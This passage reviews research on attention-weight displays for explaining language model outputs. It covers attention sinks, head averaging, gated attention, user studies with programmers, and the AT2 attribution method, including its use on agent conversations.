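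Designers can average the attention rows over the whole output, as Norkute and colleagues did for machine-written summaries, but this mixes up the sources of separate statements. Showing the weights for one generated token at a time avoids this, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes another problem. A model's attention helps it assign probabilities to all possible next tokens, not just the one it picks. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 and then writes "cat", the highlights may include words that only supported "dog".

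### Why so much weight goes to the first token

BERT's separator tokens and GPT-2's first token receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. In larger generative models, much of the attention also goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Rizwan and colleagues cite measurements by Qiu and others on a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

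A common explanation of these attention sinks has four steps:

1. Softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant cannot give every token a weight of 0.
2. The head does little harm if it puts the weight on a token with a short value vector, such as one of BERT's separators, because its output is then close to zero.
3. In a generative model, every later position can attend to the first token, but the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* argues that this makes it a natural place for surplus attention.
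4. The model learns to recognise the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer separates its vector from those of later tokens. A small set of neurons then makes the vector very long, and long vectors went with high attention.

The same study found that when a text repeats a word such as "the" many times, the repeated tokens get about as much attention as the first token normally does, so the word's meaning is very unlikely to be the reason for the high attention.

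A model can depend on a sink even if the sink's token means nothing. Rizwan and colleagues describe work by Xiao and others on models that process long streams of text and discard old tokens to save memory. Discarding the first few tokens made the models' predictions collapse, and keeping four of them prevented this.

Researchers still disagree about what sinks do. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, treat them as useful and show that they depend on context length, model depth and how developers pack the training texts together. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews one account in which a sink limits how much information the layers mix between positions, and another in which it carries global information that shapes the output. The second account cannot apply to a start marker under a causal mask, because the marker's vector is the same for every text.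 It fits sinks that appear later, such as those on image patches in models that also process pictures. A thick line to a later sink could therefore mean either that a head is idle or that it is collecting stored information.

### What happens when a display drops the first token

Sinks vary greatly between heads. *Surgery* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3 in which the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 has a weak one. Suppose a model is given a start token and "The film was not good" and is about to generate the next word. Head A puts 0.90 of its weight on the start token, and head B puts 0.10. To make the words visible, the designer drops the start token and rescales each head's remaining weights to sum to 1.

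| | Start | The | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head A, start token dropped | – | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Head B, start token dropped | – | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Heads averaged, then start token dropped | – | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
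| Start token dropped, then heads averaged | – | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

If opacity showed the original weights, head A would appear as one dark start token and five almost white words. Rescaling multiplies the words' weights by ten, so the head seems to concentrate on "film". Most of head A's output may in fact come from "film" if the start token's value vector is close to zero, but the rescaled picture doesn't show how small that output is.

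The last two rows use the same weights and differ only in the order of the steps. Rescaling each head before averaging makes the nearly idle head A count as much as head B and triples the weight on "film", so averaging first is safer. The designer could also print the start token's average share (50% here) next to the text.

### Models with fewer sinks

If sinks arise because the weights have to sum to 1, they should shrink when a head has another way to output nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by adding a gate, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The gate eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. In the larger model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to Rizwan and colleagues. When all the heads shared one gate score,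 the share fell only to 30.1%.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that strong sinks remained when the gate depended only on a token's position or identity, not on what the model had computed so far. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of gating in models with about a million parameters, so the benefit may depend on model size. In their tests, changing the training objective but not the architecture removed almost all of the sink.

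Gating makes attention displays easier to read but can also make them more misleading. Suppose a head gives "not" a weight of 0.80 and the gate multiplies the head's output by 0.05. The display shows a dark "not", although the head contributes almost nothing. In a model without gates, the reader could at least have recognised an idle head by a large weight on the first token. A display for a gated model therefore needs to show the gate as well as the weights. Kimi K3 uses such gates in its softmax layers.

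### What programmers thought of attention displays

Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, held nine online workshops with 43 employees of a large technology company. Seventeen were software engineers, and most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects. All but three had worked with AI.

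The participants imagined a programmer called Alex who uses AI to translate code, complete it or write it from a description in plain language. They first listed what Alex would want to know. The most common questions, about 16% of the total, concerned what input the model could handle. An attention display is supposed to answer questions about why the model produced a particular output, and these questions ranked seventh out of 11 categories.

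Sun and colleagues then showed a mock-up in which Alex selects a piece of generated code and the display highlights the tokens that received the most attention. The code translation example used real weights from TransCoder, which had translated the code. Participants generally expected the display to help them understand the model and decide which part of their input to change. One said, "It's what trains me as the user to use the AI better". Some wanted to select whole lines or functions instead of short spans, and others wanted an explanation in words as well.

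Changing the highlighted input will fix the output only if that input helped cause the problem, and participants did not get to try changing it. In the code translation workshops, the facilitator pointed out a bug in the model's output, so the sessions do not show whether the display would have helped anyone find the bug.

Kou and colleagues compared attention with gradient × input and SHAP. They recruited 22 computer science students with an average of 5.6 years of programming experience. Participants read eight task descriptions and the code that CodeGen had written for each. For each task, they then saw three versions of the description, each with ten tokens highlighted by a different method. The researchers hid the names of the methods and randomised their order. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7.

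| Statement (shortened) | SHAP | Gradient × input | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highlights match my own attention | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.62 |
| I want to see these highlights in real work | 5.04 | 4.56 | 3.48 |

The other statement was that the highlights explained why the model had succeeded or failed. SHAP scored 0.59 points higher than gradient × input on this and 1.26 points higher than attention. Its leads over attention on explanation and on use in real work were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Even so, 14 of the 22 participants said they lacked trust in the model after seeing the highlights. Some wanted to know which parts of the input had produced which parts of the code. The mock-up by Sun and colleagues would have shown this.

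The students thought SHAP matched their own attention best, which does not fit well with another result from the same study. Two experienced programmers had marked the important words in 1,138 task descriptions. The overlap between these words and CodeGen's ten highest-scoring tokens had an F1 score of 41.1% with SHAP and 49.2% with gradient × input. The students' eight tasks may have been unusual, or the students may have judged more than the overlap. Attention scored 45.2% with the last layer and 39.3% with all layers, and the paper is inconsistent about which version the students saw.

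The usual method also worked much better for some models than for others. For the five highest-scoring tokens, last-layer attention during code writing had an overlap of 48.9% in CodeParrot and only 12.0% in GPT-J. These figures measure plausibility, but they show that findings about attention highlights in one model may carry over poorly to another.

Highlights may also explain fewer of a stronger model's mistakes. Two of the researchers examined incorrect code using scores from a method that replaces words in the task description and measures how the output changes. They judged that the scores explained 54 of 172 errors by CodeGen (31%) and 3 of 39 by GPT-4 (8%). They did not examine correct code, so the same patterns could be just as common there.

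### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang and colleagues replaced the plain average with a learned combination of heads. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), scores a source, such as a sentence in the prompt, by its effect on a chosen part of the answer:

score of a source = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × attention from the answer to the source)

In one of their examples, a model reads a report on an American football game and answers that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while others attended to apparently unrelated text. Suppose the useful head puts 0.60 of its attention on the sentence with the answer and 0.10 on an irrelevant one, while another head puts 0.05 on the first and 0.75 on the second. The plain average ranks the irrelevant sentence first, at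 0.425 against 0.325. With coefficients of 0.9 for the useful head and 0.1 for the other, the sentence with the answer scores 0.545 and the irrelevant one 0.165.

*RCStat* (2025) illustrates the same contrast within a single layer, where the best head attended to the correct number and the worst attended mostly to irrelevant tokens.

AT2 learns the coefficients once for each model:

1. The model answers 2,000 prompts.
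2. For each prompt, the researchers block attention to a random half or so of the source tokens and record how probable the original answer still is. They do this 32 times.
3. They adjust the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens follows the recorded probabilities as closely as possible.

This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

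Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each dataset, using versions of Llama, Phi and DeepSeek with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much less probable the answer became when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as a method that needs at least 32 extra runs for every new answer, even with Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention was quite inaccurate.

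The scores also helped with a practical task. On 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, the model gave better answers when the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest.

Some of the poor results for averaged highlights may therefore come from the averaging rather than the weights themselves. But AT2 does not show that attention weights alone can explain a model's output, because the researchers had to run experiments that removed text to find out which heads to rely on. AT2 also adds up the effects of separate sources, so it misses interactions, such as when two sentences both contain the answer.

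These results concern the accuracy of the scores, but people might still misread the highlights. The publicly available AT2 Python package can already display the scores, so a user test would be fairly easy to set up. Some participants would see highlights from the plain average and others would see AT2's, in the same colours. All would predict which sentence the model needed for its answer, and the researchers could check these predictions by removing each sentence and running the model again.

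### When the source is several messages back

AT2's advantage over average attention was less consistent in *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), which compared the two on conversations between users and AI agents. Each method had to find which earlier messages a statement depended on. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of conversations.

| | Links between messages (F1) | Original sources found |
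|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, average attention | 39.5% | 34.6% |
| ConFETTI, AT2 | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| TauBench, average attention | 20.3% | 18.6% |
| TauBench, AT2 | 17.0% | 21.0% |

AT2 found slightly more of the original sources but was no better at finding the links. The correct answers came from language models that traced where the information appeared, with some human checks. This standard differs from the effect of removing text, so the results do not contradict those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

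Both methods missed most of the original sources, partly because later messages often repeat or summarise earlier ones. In one conversation, an airline's agent says that the customer's travel insurance will provide a full refund. That claim depends on the customer's health reason and on an insurance record from much earlier in the conversation. The method that scores all the messages at once ranked the confirmation of the cancelled booking first, but that message contains nothing about insurance, so a user who checked only it could not have verified the claim.

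Tang and colleagues therefore applied the attribution method repeatedly, tracing each important message back to the messages it depended on. With average attention and AT2, this raised the share of original sources found on TauBench from 18% to 87% on average across four models, a far larger gain than the difference between the two methods. For long conversations, a display that lets users trace a claim back step by step may be more useful than better highlights for the final answer.

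### Access to the weights

Providers of closed models generally do not let users see attention weights. Kou and colleagues could test GPT-4 only by changing its input and observing the output, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's weights or its number of attention heads. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) raises the same problem for studies that inspect a model's internals, and instead uses a method that, like SHAP, only changes the input.

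Even with open models, the attention weights may not be available to display, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute them without storing the full matrix. The software then has to recompute the weights it needs, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was still much quicker than running the whole model again.

Tang and colleagues did not have access to GPT-4.1's attention weights, so they ran conversations written by GPT-4.1 through open models and used those models' attention instead. This can help a user find text that supports a statement, but it does not show what GPT-4.1 relied on. If GPT-4.1's answer had come from its training rather than from a document in the conversation, an open model's attention could still highlight the sentence that matched the answer.
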